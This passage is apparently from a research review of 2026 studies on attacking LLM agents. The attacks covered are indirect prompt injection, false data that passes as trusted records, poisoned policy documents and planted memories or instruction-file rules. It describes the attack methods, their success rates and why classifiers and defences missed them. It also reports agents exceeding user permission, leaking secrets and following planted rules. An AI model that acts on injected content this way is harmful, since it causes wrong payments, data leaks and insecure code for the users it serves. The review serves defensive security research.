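The harmless conversation helped the attacker here, mainly when the injection used a detail from it to demand prompt action. Such injections raised overall attack success on AgentDojo by 14.9 points over a reference version written without access to the conversation. Two other ways of using the detail changed it by only −1.4 and +1.4 points. Han and colleagues kept the conversation's length fixed and used an openly malicious injection, so their results can't show whether ordinary history protects an agent against benign injected content.

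*Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) tests detectors built on hidden states. It uses a benchmark called ASEval, which pairs each attacked run with a clean version of the same run. This pairing would supply the comparison between the table's two rows if ASEval inserted harmless facts, but it inserts instructions. Rashidi's test of injection depth is closer to the comparison between the columns, but it used overt commands and short tasks.

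## Experiments with false facts and policies that contain no command

Most of the injections described so far included a command at some point, even when harmless text came first. An injected false statement can work without one, and safety training and guard models are less suited to catching it. An agent also cannot ignore the facts in its tool results, because it needs them to do its task. For example, an agent paying an invoice has to read the amount from those results.

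### Claims of permission

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested whether guard models detect a false claim of permission. They generated 4,200 pairs of business emails, each pair differing in one clause. In one email, the clause was a claim of authority, such as a statement that company policy already allowed the assistant to send replies. In the other, it was an ordinary request or a statement that an automatic reply would be fine.

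Two guard models from Meta barely distinguished the versions. Prompt Guard scored 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. A detector trained on such claims would probably do better, but it still couldn't determine which claims were true.

The false claims of authority had little effect on the agents themselves, which often exceeded the user's permission without them. The user had asked only for a summary, so the agents should not have replied to any of the emails. Llama-3.3-70B replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority and 49.8% of the others. SecAlign-70B, a version of the same model with extra training against prompt injection, replied to 88.2% and 85.1%, respectively.

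Rewording a command to disguise it can have a larger effect. In *The Framing Gap* (2026), GPT-4o resisted all ten types of obvious injection. When the researchers rewrote one type as part of the task's technical specification, the model leaked a secret in 40% of runs, including every run for two of the variants. The rewritten texts still told the agent what to do, so this is only indirect evidence about statements that contain no command. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, which further limits the evidence.

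### Orders and statements on web pages

In *CLAWSAFETY*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim about wording, based on a benchmark of 120 scenarios in five simulated workplaces, including a finance department and a law office. In each scenario, an agent worked through a conversation of up to 64 turns and encountered the attacker's content in an email, a web page or a skill file, which contains reusable instructions for the agent. The researchers tested five models on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and also ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on two other agent frameworks. They ran each scenario three times for each combination of model and framework, for a total of 2,520 runs, all in isolated test environments. The table shows attack success rates on OpenClaw.

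| Model | Overall | Web page | Email | Skill file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 20.0% | 45.0% | 55.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.0% | 37.5% | 55.0% | 72.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.8% | 45.0% | 60.0% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 67.5% | 52.5% | 67.5% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 75.0% | 60.0% | 75.0% | 90.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never forwarded credentials to an unauthorised address or carried out a destructive action, such as deleting production files. GPT-5.1 did these things in 60–63% of cases, but each category had only 15 scenarios. Sonnet's restraint also seems to have depended on recognising what it was doing, since it copied secrets into reports and email drafts in 65% of the scenarios that tested for this.

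These rates combine orders and statements, so they do not measure the effect of wording. The evidence on wording comes from showing Sonnet three web pages styled as compliance alerts. Two of them told the agent to update a record. Sonnet checked the first against four other sources and left the record alone. It called the second a prompt injection attack, although it repeated the attacker's false value in its warning. The third page only stated that an identifier did not match the live system. Sonnet accepted this without checking and reported it to a vice-president as a serious problem.

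Wei and colleagues conclude that orders prompt an agent to check but statements do not. Three cases with one model are too few to establish this. The pages also differed in more than grammar. The orders asked Sonnet to change a record, while the statement led it to include a false finding in a report. An agent might reasonably check more carefully before changing a record.

During development, they tried 12 successive designs in which web dashboards showed agents false values but gave no command. No model accepted the false values. The agents had local files with different values and trusted those instead. Gemini did accept an alert that falsely reported the correct account as sanctioned and gave a replacement number, but Sonnet rejected such alerts.

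These failures suggest that the supplier attack is harder than it seems. An agent that compares the account number on the website with the one on file may well keep the one on file. In a similar test, an agent treated a changed payment detail in a single email as likely fraud because it conflicted with five other sources. That attack worked once the researchers had planted the false number in five places, including meeting notes and an audit record. Someone who controls only a supplier's website could not do that. The supplier attack would be easier against a firm with no earlier record of the supplier's account.

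Familiar names also made agents less careful. In eight scenarios that tested for leaks, Sonnet disclosed all 40 planted secrets when the workspace identified colleagues by name and the attacker's emails used those names. When job titles replaced the names, it disclosed 19. A matching name is weak evidence of identity, since outsiders can often find staff names online.

Longer conversations also helped the attacker. In a sample of eight finance scenarios, the success rate against Sonnet rose from 50.0% with 10 turns to 77.5% with 64. The long version ended with 16 requests for documents, each giving the agent another chance to leak something, and a 10-turn conversation has room for far fewer. The result therefore may not contradict Sun and colleagues' finding that ordinary tasks made agents safer.

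### False data that passes as a trusted record

Some facts in a tool result are more reliable than others. In an email, for example, the service fills in the sender's address, but the sender writes the body. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that exploit this difference. An outsider writes text in a field they control, such as an email body, and the model misreads part of it as a separate record from the service. The software correctly separates the outsider's text from the service's data, but the model reads both as one stream of text.

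Choi and colleagues separate the agent's instructions, I, from its trusted data, T, and its untrusted data, U. If M is the model and A is the attacker's text, the two kinds of attack are:

Instruction injection: M(I, T, U + A) ≈ M(I + A, T, U)

Data injection: M(I, T, U + A) ≈ M(I, T + A, U)

In both cases, the attacker can add text only to U. A successful instruction injection makes the model act as if that text were part of its instructions, while a successful data injection makes it act as if the text were trusted data, without changing the instructions. The supplier case is simpler than either because the agent can correctly identify the number as website text and still believe it.

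The researchers first asked six models simple questions about tool results, such as who wrote the first comment. The models were GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. When the results were structured records such as emails and calendar entries, the models returned the attacker's false data in 31.3–43.3% of cases. When the results were descriptions of web pages, the rate ranged from 33.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to 100% for both GPT models.

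They then tested an agent using GPT-5.2 on AgentDojo, with 108 data injections and the benchmark's 935 existing instruction injections. The instruction attacks succeeded in 0.2% of cases without an added defence. The data attacks did much better:

| Added defence | How it works | Success of data injection |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Classifies incoming text | 50.0% |
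| AlignmentCheck | A model compares actions with the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Makes a plan before reading outside data | 40.7% |
| Randomised field names | Make trusted records harder to imitate | 28.7% |
| CaMeL without policies | A model without tools reads the outside data | 25.0% |
| Progent | Restricts tool calls by policy | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict version | Also tracks where data came from and what it influences | 0.0% |

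The input classifier detected none of the 108 data injections. AlignmentCheck flagged 14 cases for human review but identified the false data as the reason in only one. These failures are understandable because the agent was still doing what the user had asked. Strict tracking stopped every attack, but the agent then completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% without a defence.

The gap between 0.2% and 49.1% probably overstates how much more dangerous false data is than injected instructions. The instruction attacks came from a benchmark published in 2024, while the data attacks were made for this test. Some successful attacks also produced wrong answers rather than harmful actions. A human reviewer might notice something odd about text that imitates a service's records, so such text is not always benign in the sense used here.

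The attacks also worked on real products. Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source browser agent Nanobrowser clicked a button the attacker had chosen. The coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI mistook a stranger's comment for the project maintainer's and ran the command it suggested. In another test, they approved a code change after reading a forged record of a review. ChatGPT Atlas resisted the button attack because it gives page elements unpredictable labels.

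Asking the user for confirmation did not solve the problem. Claude in Chrome asked for permission to click without identifying the button. Claude Code's request described the attacker's command as the maintainer's suggestion, so the user saw the same false claim that had misled the agent.

Choi and colleagues reported the vulnerabilities to the vendors before submitting the paper. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google acknowledged the reports but may not have fixed the problems. Nanobrowser had not replied.

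### False policies in a shared document store

Agents need to know an organisation's rules as well as its facts, and an attacker can invent both. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) wrote or generated 70 documents in the style of financial and healthcare compliance policies. Each encouraged agents to include an identifier, such as a customer or patient number, in reports where the researchers considered it prohibited. Some did not name the identifier.

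Three agents shared a document store that also held 90 genuine policies. One agent retrieved policies, one summarised them and one wrote the final report. The store did not record who had uploaded a document, so in later sessions a planted policy looked like any other. Of the 70 planted documents, 65 increased violations when added. In 59 of those 65 cases, the agent cited the document as an authority in its reasoning before complying.

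On average, the documents raised the violation rate by 69 percentage points with gpt-oss-20b, the main model, and by 51 to 64 points with four other models. But the size of these effects depends on how violations are identified. In one comparison, a text search found the prohibited identifier in 19.5% of outputs, while a model acting as judge counted violations in 87.7%. Ahad and colleagues say that in the additional cases, the output conveyed the identifier without naming it, which is harder to verify.

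According to the abstract, four safety classifiers made no detections at 510 checkpoints, but the results in the body of the paper show that two of them did flag some content. LlamaGuard 3 flagged 20% of the final reports, and WildGuard flagged 30% of them, as well as 14% of the documents at upload. AprielGuard, which its developers trained to recognise poisoned memory, detected nothing at 508 checkpoints, and Granite Guardian also detected nothing. Of the 70 documents, 54 met the researchers' criteria for success and passed all four classifiers throughout.

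Ahad and colleagues attribute the missed detections to the documents' policy style. To test this, they rewrote five of the documents as blunt commands. WildGuard flagged four of the five, which supports their explanation for that classifier. AprielGuard and Granite Guardian each flagged only one, so policy wording cannot be the main reason these two missed the documents. A request to include a customer number in an internal report may lack the signs of harm that they detect.

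### Whether investigators would blame the model

Ahad and colleagues also argue that an organisation would respond to these violations by retraining its model, and that the violations would continue because the document was still there. They call this the *misattribution gap*. According to their abstract, the attribution system confidently attributed all 64 failures examined to the model.

Only one of the three automated methods tested did that. Another attributed the fault to the model in 32 cases and to the memory in 32, and the last returned "memory ambiguous" every time. No human investigators took part. The paper also says that 31 real organisations are caught in this cycle of retraining, but it earlier describes the source as covering 31 companies that were poisoning the memory of AI assistants.

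The paper offers a proof that no audit of the model can distinguish a poisoned document store from a misaligned model. The proof replaces the planted policy with neutral filler and treats the resulting session records as indistinguishable. That holds if the auditor looks only at outputs and classifier verdicts, but the records also include the retrieved text, which differs between the two cases. An investigator could read this text, and in 59 of 65 cases the agent's reasoning would point to the right document.

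Investigators could also remove documents one at a time and run the agents again. Ahad and colleagues did this and identified the planted document in 21 of 24 attack scenarios where the violation recurred, with no false alarms in 14 harmless scenarios. An organisation that examines only the model therefore risks misidentifying the cause of a violation, but it can avoid this if it keeps good records.

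### True details used as reasons

An attacker can also exploit true facts. In *ContextLure*, Han and colleagues used a detail from a harmless conversation to justify an unauthorised action. Across the four models in the main comparison, the attack's success rate on AgentDojo ranged from 11.2% for GLM-5.1 to 41.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

On InjecAgent, ContextLure succeeded in 87.3% of cases, compared with 40.8% for the benchmark's standard injections. But an existing attack that imitates a model's chat format and uses no details from the conversation succeeded in 85.8%. On AgentDojo with Qwen3.5-27B, ContextLure and the chat-format attack also differed by only 1.5 percentage points.

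A further test on AgentDojo separated the detail from the way the attacker presented the request:

| Attack success rate | No detail from the conversation | With a detail |
|---|---|---|
| Standard wording | 24.6% | 29.5% |
| Persuasive wording | 38.0% | 44.6% |

The detail added five to seven points, while persuasive wording added 13 to 15. Han and colleagues tested five defences. Against two of them, the commercial filter Lakera Guard and repetition of the user's request, persuasive attacks did slightly worse with the detail than without it. The researchers did not publish the number of cases or the uncertainty for these figures, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Most of the attacks' improvement seems to have come from pressure in the injected message, not from the harmless conversation.

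### Deception and weakened judgement

Injected text that states false facts can lead to a harmful action either by deceiving an otherwise careful agent about the situation or by weakening the agent's judgement about what the situation permits. One way to distinguish these is to ask whether the action would be appropriate if everything the text claims were true. If it would be, as in the supplier case, the agent was deceived; otherwise, its judgement failed.

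| Study | Would the action be appropriate if the content were true? | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, statement on a web page | Yes, a report should mention a real mismatch | Deception |
| Choi and colleagues | Yes, for example when the user asked for the maintainer's fix | Deception |
| Ahad and colleagues | Yes under company policy, although it might break the law | Mostly deception |
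| Han and colleagues | No, a transfer that really failed does not authorise a different one | Weakened judgement, possibly with some deception |

Han and colleagues provide the best evidence of weakened judgement here, because persuasive wording made the same kind of unauthorised action more likely. But some of their messages also claimed consequences that may have been false, so deception may explain part of the effect. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiment, agents often replied to neutral emails without permission, which shows poor judgement without deception. But every condition included a suggested reply, so the experiment cannot show how much the emails weakened the agents' judgement.

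Deception about one fact could also make an agent less careful in general. To test this, researchers could give an agent a false fact and then offer it an unrelated harmful action. If it took that action more often than an agent given a true fact of the same length, the false fact would have weakened its judgement as well as deceived it. None of these studies made that comparison.

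## Experiments with content kept from one request and used in a later one

In the supplier case, the false statement has to influence a payment made a week after the agent reads it. The agent must save the account number, retrieve it when the payment is due and act on it, so the attack's chance of success is the product of the success rates at these three stages.

Several groups measured these rates in 2026. At every stage, the results range from almost 0% to almost 100%, depending on the kind of memory, the model and the later request.

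### Routes into memory

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe four ways for an outsider's text to enter an agent's long-term memory. The text can contain an instruction to save something. It can also state a plausible fact, which the agent may save because its standing instructions often tell it to save anything relevant. When the context fills up and the agent summarises it, a claim that appears in several places looks important and may end up in the summary. An attacker can trigger this summary by making the text long enough. Finally, some agents turn a completed task into a reusable skill, including any step that the attacker added. If the agent later refines the skill, it treats every step that ran without an error as sound.

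Only the first route needs a command to save something, so a filter that looks for such commands would miss the others.

The paper counts an attack as successful if the agent's memory afterwards contains the planted content or a paraphrase of it. The average success rate of 50.5% on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, therefore measures how often the agents saved the content, not how often they acted on it.

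### Whether the agent saves the text

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested whether a document could make an assistant save a false memory about its user, such as that the user always wants exported files uploaded to an outside address. They added the attack to news articles, legal filings, code and other realistic documents, in 700 combinations of document and goal. Of these, 500 were meant to change the assistant's opinions or manner, and 200 to change how it used its tools. To develop the attack, the researchers had one model propose wordings and another explain why they failed, until they had a template that worked with many documents and goals.

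The table shows how often the false memory was in the store afterwards. The model itself selected what to save in the first two columns, while a separate program read the conversation and selected what to save in the last column.

| Model | Behaviour goals | Tool-use goals | Tool-use goals, separate program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 61.5% |
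| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 82.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 59.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 5.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 13 of the 200 memories about tool use (the paper's text gives 15, but 6.5% of 200 is 13). It often refused explicitly, while the other models tended to ignore failed attacks silently. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* reports a similar pattern in its four-session test, where Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models mostly did not store the attacker's instruction to forward emails.

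The software around the model also affects how often it saves false memories. GPT-5.5 saved fewer when Pulipaka and colleagues ran it with a set-up modelled on Claude's or Gemini's, which present documents and memory tools differently. Claude stayed fairly resistant to the tool-use goals even in more permissive set-ups, so its training probably explains part of its resistance.

In a manual test on the companies' own websites, the attack worked in 24 of 25 cases on both ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers chose these cases from attacks that had already succeeded, so the result is consistent with Claude's low rate in the table.

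The documents contained an instruction designed to make the assistant save something, so their text was not benign. The saved memory, however, could pass for an ordinary user preference. A filter therefore has a better chance of catching this attack when the document arrives than when the assistant retrieves the memory.

### Fact stores and instruction files

In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Code and Codex, two coding agents that load an instruction file from the user's workspace at the start of each session and can consult other files it mentions. The workspace's rules told the agents to save anything useful without asking permission, but early attempts to use outside content to make them overwrite these files with malicious rules did not readily succeed. The researchers therefore put the malicious rules there themselves, as if the user had copied a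 configuration from an online forum without reading it closely.

They compare this situation to *stored cross-site scripting*, an attack in which a website saves an attacker's code and delivers it to later visitors. A planted rule is similar because it can affect every session that loads the file. An ordinary indirect injection works when the agent fetches a certain page, so it is more like *reflected* cross-site scripting, in which the code arrives with a particular request and affects only the response to it.

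The kind of memory is probably one reason the agents were reluctant to overwrite their files while GPT-5.5 had a rate of 99.8%, even though GPT-5.5 was also one of the models that Gadgil and colleagues ran in Codex. An assistant that keeps a list of facts about its user has a tool for adding to the list and is meant to use it often. An instruction file contains standing rules, and the researchers suggest that agents treat it as more privileged.

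The attacks also differed in how much effort went into them. Pulipaka and colleagues got GPT-5.5 to save the false memory in 99.8% of cases with the optimised template, but in only 4.2% with a simpler attack, a fake user review at the end of the document. Gadgil and colleagues describe their attempts as an initial exploration and give no success rate. The two papers therefore agree that simple attacks seldom make GPT-5.5 change its memory. Nobody seems to have published a test of an optimised attack on Codex's or Claude Code's instruction files, so their resistance to one is unknown.

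### Whether the text comes back

Some files enter the context in every session, but most memory systems search for entries that resemble the current request. Pulipaka and colleagues mixed false memories about tool use with ordinary ones in a memory store and had a separate model select the relevant ones. The model selected the false memory for 94–98% of requests on the same subject and 13–18% of requests on other subjects. For memories about the assistant's behaviour, the ranges were 90–95% and 3–8%.

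An attacker can improve these odds without seeing the store. The researchers had a model reword each false memory. Among the versions that kept the original meaning, they chose the one with the highest average similarity to requests the user might make later. The supplier attack would hardly need this step, because a request to pay the supplier is already similar to a record of the supplier's account.

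Retrieval also depends on how a system stores what it has read. Yang and colleagues compared five widely available memory systems by giving an agent a series of tasks, each in a new session. The attacker's instruction, such as to transfer $10 to an account, appeared once, in a tool result during the first session. The table gives the results for GPT-5.6 Luna with the unoptimised attack.

| Memory system | What it keeps | Saved | Retrieved in later tasks | Acted on when retrieved | Acted on in all later tasks |
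|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes about whole sessions | 98.9% | 89.8% | 23.4% | 21.0% |
| Memora | Facts with links to the original sessions | 97.9% | 86.2% | 23.7% | 20.4% |
| Letta | A core that is always in context, plus searchable history | 98.9% | 64.9% | 23.6% | 15.3% |
| Mem0 | Facts extracted from each session | 60.8% | 56.7% | 13.9% | 7.9% |
| Graphiti | Sessions, and relations between people and things | 98.4% | 33.4% | 23.2% | 7.8% |

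The retrieval rate already includes runs where the system saved nothing, so the last column is the product of the two before it. For A-MEM, 89.8% × 23.4% is 21.0%.

Four systems saved some version of the instruction in nearly every run, but their later results differ by a factor of almost three, mainly because of retrieval. In one banking run, Graphiti stored the instruction word for word, but its search returned only facts about relations, not the instruction. Mem0, by contrast, often discarded the instruction when it reduced a session to facts. A short false fact might survive that step more easily than a command.

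A memory that already holds many conversations offers more protection. When Yang and colleagues loaded about 50 earlier conversations into each system before the first task, the retrieval rate fell by more than 30 percentage points for A-MEM and Memora, and from 55.7% to 7.9% for Letta. With this history, the agent acted on the instruction in 0–5.3% of later tasks, depending on the system. Tests with an almost empty memory can therefore overstate the risk to long-standing users.

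But a small risk per task becomes a large one over a whole run. With Memora, the attack's success rate per task was 5.3%, yet it succeeded at least once in 45.2% of runs, and a single success may be enough to divert a payment.

### Whether the agent acts on it

In *Hidden in Memory*, agents given requests related to the false memories retrieved them 94–98% of the time in tests with tool-use goals. The share of retrieved memories that changed what the agent did ranged from 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 89% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the request was on another subject, the share was 6–17%. The paper's abstract matches the results table in describing 60–89% as how often agents acted on retrieved memories, but its introduction gives the same range as the retrieval rate.

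Claude's protection therefore came almost entirely from the first stage, because it rarely saved these memories but acted on most of them once the researchers had put them in its store. Multiplying its three rates (6.5% × 94% × 60%) gives about 3.7%. Pulipaka and colleagues estimate that the whole attack succeeds in 3.0–66.0% of cases for tool-use goals with related requests, and in 41.0–73.9% for behaviour goals.

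They argue that the rates are high at this stage because a relevant false memory looks like useful context. An agent can follow a supposed preference and still appear to do what the user asked.

The rules planted in Claude Code and Codex differ in how easy their harm is to recognise. One rule required the agent to include code in every new file that would print the user's private security key, supposedly for a licence audit. A second required it to install an old version of a software package with known vulnerabilities. A third required it to recommend a particular credit card whenever the user asked about money. Gadgil and colleagues ran each combination of model and rule ten times, with an ordinary request from the user.

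| Model | Print the private key | Install the vulnerable package | Recommend the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

The two stronger models never printed the key, but usually installed the package. This fits a safety response that depends on recognising the harm, because requests for a particular version of a package are routine in software projects. Opus 4.7 refused only once, after noticing that the version was vulnerable. GPT-5.2 installed the package in 0% of runs, but this is less reassuring than it looks, because the model seemed to accept the rule as legitimate and left the installation to the user.

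The Claude models may have done well in the credit card case because the workspace also contained a rule against favouring brands. Both models pointed out the contradiction in some runs. This fits earlier evidence from Wei and colleagues that agents catch false data more easily when another source contradicts it.

Each rule was in a different file, so differences between the columns could come from the file as well as the kind of harm. Ten runs is also a small sample. An agent that printed the key a quarter of the time would still have about a 6% chance of never printing it in ten runs.

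A low rate at this stage can also mean that the later request gave the agent no occasion to cause harm. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, the user's last request was to review stored policies and draft an email. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 never sent the document to the attacker in 40 runs each, but they hardly sent any emails. When a follow-up request supplied the content and asked the agent to send it, the attack succeeded in 20 of 20 runs for GPT-5.4, 5 of 20 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 6 of 20 for Haiku.

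The paper tested 29 model versions from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the original request. Seven sent the document to the attacker in at least nine of ten runs, and another 11 did so less often. Newer models were not consistently safer. GPT-5 sent it in one run of ten, while its successor GPT-5.1 sent it in all ten.

### Direct and delayed attacks

These results don't show whether an attack is more effective when it goes through memory than when it acts immediately. Li and colleagues made that comparison in *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, which introduced the notation of planting and triggering. Their benchmark has 1,896 test cases, with harms that include unauthorised payments, stolen accounts and leaked personal data. Another model simulated the results of the agent's tool calls. In the delayed cases, the malicious content was planted during one harmless request and triggered by the next.

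The attacker used one of three strategies. A *planted instruction* tells the agent to do something harmful when a later request gives it an opportunity. An *instruction with a gap* does the same but omits a detail that the agent has to get from the user. A *corrupted fact* is a false value, such as the wrong product number, that the agent uses in an action the user requested.

For each strategy, the researchers compared a direct attack within one request to attacks through three kinds of persistent state: the conversation history, a searchable memory and a library of reusable skills. The table shows the mean success rates for seven models.

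| Strategy | Direct | Through conversation history | Through memory | Through skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction | 8.8% | 27.0% | 32.4% | 39.2% |
| Instruction with a gap | 0.5% | 25.7% | 31.5% | 39.0% |
| Corrupted fact | 14.1% | 68.9% | 40.7% | 58.8% |

On average, the delayed attack succeeded more often than the direct one in all nine comparisons, but some models differed greatly. With planted instructions, Gemini 3.1 Pro's attack success rate rose from 6.2% in the direct test to 92.6% through skills, while Llama-3.3-70B's fell from 3.1% to 0%. GPT-5.4 never followed a planted instruction from the conversation history but followed about 35% of those in memory or skills. Results were more consistent for corrupted facts, where all seven models did worse than in the direct test for every kind of persistent state.

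In one run, the attacker's instruction was incomplete, and the user supplied the missing details. Qwen3.5-Plus had saved the attacker's note in a skill for finding places. When the user later asked for nearby coffee shops, the agent asked for the ID of a private code repository and the name of a collaborator. The user provided both, and the agent gave the collaborator access to the repository before listing the coffee shops. Asking the user did not work as a safety check in this case because the agent asked only for what the attacker needed.

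Some of the differences within each row may come from the attack wording rather than from any effect of storage itself on the safety response. Each combination of strategy and persistent state had its own wording, which the researchers had refined on a few separate cases.

For corrupted facts, the user's request can also explain much of the increase. In a direct test, Qwen3.5-Flash asked for confirmation before deleting a product from an online shop. In the delayed version, the user had asked it to remove a discontinued product, and it deleted the product whose number the attacker had supplied. As in the supplier case, the attacker deceived the model rather than weakening its judgement.

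Two reviewers independently checked 100 of the rules used to decide whether an attack had succeeded. They agreed on 97, including nine that both judged to be wrong.

Before Yang and colleagues optimised their attack, it was less effective after a delay. It succeeded in 21–25% of the sessions in which the agent first read it, but in only 8–21% of later tasks. They then had a model revise the attack for later sessions, using a description of each memory system and feedback from practice runs. The revised attack succeeded more often in later tasks than in the first session on all five systems. With Letta, it succeeded in 46.3% of later tasks and 25.8% of first sessions. An attack that fails at first may therefore still work later, particularly if its author designed it to.

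### Checking the product

Li and colleagues counted how often the agent updated its memory or skills, so saving can be separated from what happened afterwards. Corrupted facts led to an update in 1,427 of 2,100 runs (68.0%), and 1,044 of those 1,427 runs (73.2%) ended in success. Multiplying the two percentages gives 49.7%, the overall success rate for memory and skills combined. The table shows the same calculation for each strategy, with retrieval and action combined in the second column of figures.

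| Strategy and place | Saved | Succeeded, if saved | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction, memory | 84.1% | 38.5% | 32.4% |
| Planted instruction, skills | 81.3% | 48.2% | 39.2% |
| Instruction with a gap, memory | 72.6% | 43.4% | 31.5% |
| Instruction with a gap, skills | 73.6% | 52.9% | 39.0% |
| Corrupted fact, memory | 70.3% | 57.9% | 40.7% |
| Corrupted fact, skills | 65.6% | 89.6% | 58.8% |

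Agents saved corrupted facts less often than instructions, but the facts they did save were much more likely to mislead them. A defence that only made agents better at resisting commands would have little effect on the results in the last two rows.

The product can also make a weak model look safe. In a separate test of Qwen3 models, corrupted facts in skills misled the smallest model (4 billion parameters) in 1.3% of cases and the largest (32 billion) in 53.7%. When the false fact was in the conversation history instead, it misled the smallest model in 88.0% of cases and the largest in 75.3%. The small model apparently did well with corrupted skills because it was bad at saving and using skills, not because it was better at spotting false facts. As models get better at managing their own memory, they could become easier to attack in this way unless their judgement improves too.

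Qwen3.5-Flash resisted the attacks better than Gemini 3 Flash while completing about as many of the users' tasks. The attacks succeeded in 11.2% of cases on Qwen3.5-Flash and 55.6% on Gemini 3 Flash. During the attacks, Qwen3.5-Flash completed 66.0% of the users' tasks and Gemini 3 Flash completed 65.2%.

### Time, new sessions and copies

The supplier attack works only if the stored number still affects the agent after many unrelated requests. Li and colleagues tested this kind of persistence on Qwen3.5-Plus by placing ordinary requests between the point where a corrupted fact was planted and the point where it was used. Across 20 interactions, the attack's success rate fell from 62.7% to 40.7% when the fact was in the conversation history. It fell much less when the fact was in memory (49.3% to 42.7%) or skills (68.5% to 63.1%). Each figure is based on about 150 cases, so these two smaller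 drops could be due to chance. Ordinary requests seem to weaken the effect of a false fact more when it is in the history than when the agent has stored it separately.

Saved content can also cause harm in a new session. When the agent had saved the content but the attack had failed, the researchers tried once more in a new session. For Qwen3.5-Plus, this raised the share of corrupted facts saved in memory that eventually caused harm from 60.7% to 94.3%. The share rose from 41.0% to 85.6% for instructions planted in memory, but only from 27.2% to 28.6% for instructions planted in skills. The higher figures count success in either of two attempts. A second attempt in the original session might also have raised these shares, so it is unclear whether the new session made the agent more vulnerable.

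Harmless details of the later request can affect whether planted instructions succeed more than the request's timing does. In a test of 50 cases on Qwen3.5-Plus, instructions planted in the conversation history succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 88% when the user's request also mentioned a deadline. According to the paper, the task and the planted instruction were the same in both conditions.

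Stored content can also multiply, because when an agent obeys a planted instruction, its memory system may record what it did, and that record becomes a second copy. In Yang and colleagues' tests with A-MEM, about 40% of the retrievals that contained the attacker's instruction included a later copy, and about 63% did after optimisation. The researchers suggest that several matching entries make an instruction look like an established practice.

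Something similar may have happened with Claude Haiku 4.5. In a three-session test, it printed the private key in six of ten runs in the first session and all ten in the third. The second session was unrelated. Gadgil and colleagues attribute the rise to a file Haiku wrote in the first session, which already contained the harmful code and served as a model for the next one. This is plausible, but Haiku printed the key in eight of ten runs in the single-session test, so chance could explain part of the increase.

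Claude Opus 4.7 never printed the key in these sessions, but the rule was still in the file at the end of every run. Opus typically warned the user and asked before deleting anything. This respects the user's control of the files but leaves the rule in place for the next session, which may use a weaker model. GPT-5.2 removed the rule in all ten runs and wrote its own rule against exposing secrets. But it also moved the instruction to install the vulnerable package into its main instruction file, where every later session would load it.

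The order of the planted rules also mattered. Opus 4.7 installed the vulnerable package in seven of ten runs when the rule to install it came after the credit card rule, but in none when it came after the private key rule. GPT-5.5 installed it in three runs after the credit card rule and in none after the private key rule. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that an openly malicious rule makes an agent suspicious of what follows. If so, an attacker would do better to make every entry look harmless, although the number of runs is small.

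### Working tools

Most of these experiments used simulated tools. Li and colleagues checked their results by repeating their experiment in OpenCode, an agent framework for programming, with real files, databases and web pages in isolated workspaces. They added the attacker's text to a page that the agent retrieved for one request and then made a second, harmless request. An attack counted as successful only if the agent found the page, kept the content in the intended place and later carried out the harmful action.

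The attacks succeeded in 40.0% of 150 cases with Qwen3.5-Plus and 39.3% with DeepSeek-V3.2. Corrupted facts again worked best, at 60.0% and 74.0%, while planted instructions succeeded in 46.0% and 18.0%. The vulnerability therefore does not occur only with simulated tools. However, the tasks and data were artificial, and both models ran without their reasoning mode.

### Statements and commands in memory

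Few of these attacks were benign in the sense used here. The fabricated user memories came with an instruction to save them. The corrupted facts in the benchmark by Li and colleagues could also come in text that made the agent change a saved value, even if the value itself looked ordinary.

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, came closer to testing plain statements. They sent emails and calendar invitations to simulated office assistants whose memories already contained a week of ordinary work. Each of the 16 attacks had a *directive* version, which contained orders, and a *descriptive* version, which contained a false statement or a polite request. One email, very similar to the supplier case, gives a new email address for a colleague. When the user later asks the assistant to write to that colleague, the message goes to the attacker.

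Across five memory systems and four models, the agents saved the attacker's content in about 98% of cases. Most of the systems saved whatever arrived, so this figure is weak evidence of the agents' judgement. Agents using GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash retrieved the content in about 94% of cases. After retrieval, the attack changed the agent's behaviour in about 60% of cases on average. ExpeL, which stores past tasks as examples rather than facts, had the lowest rates, with the attack succeeding in 28–63% of cases.

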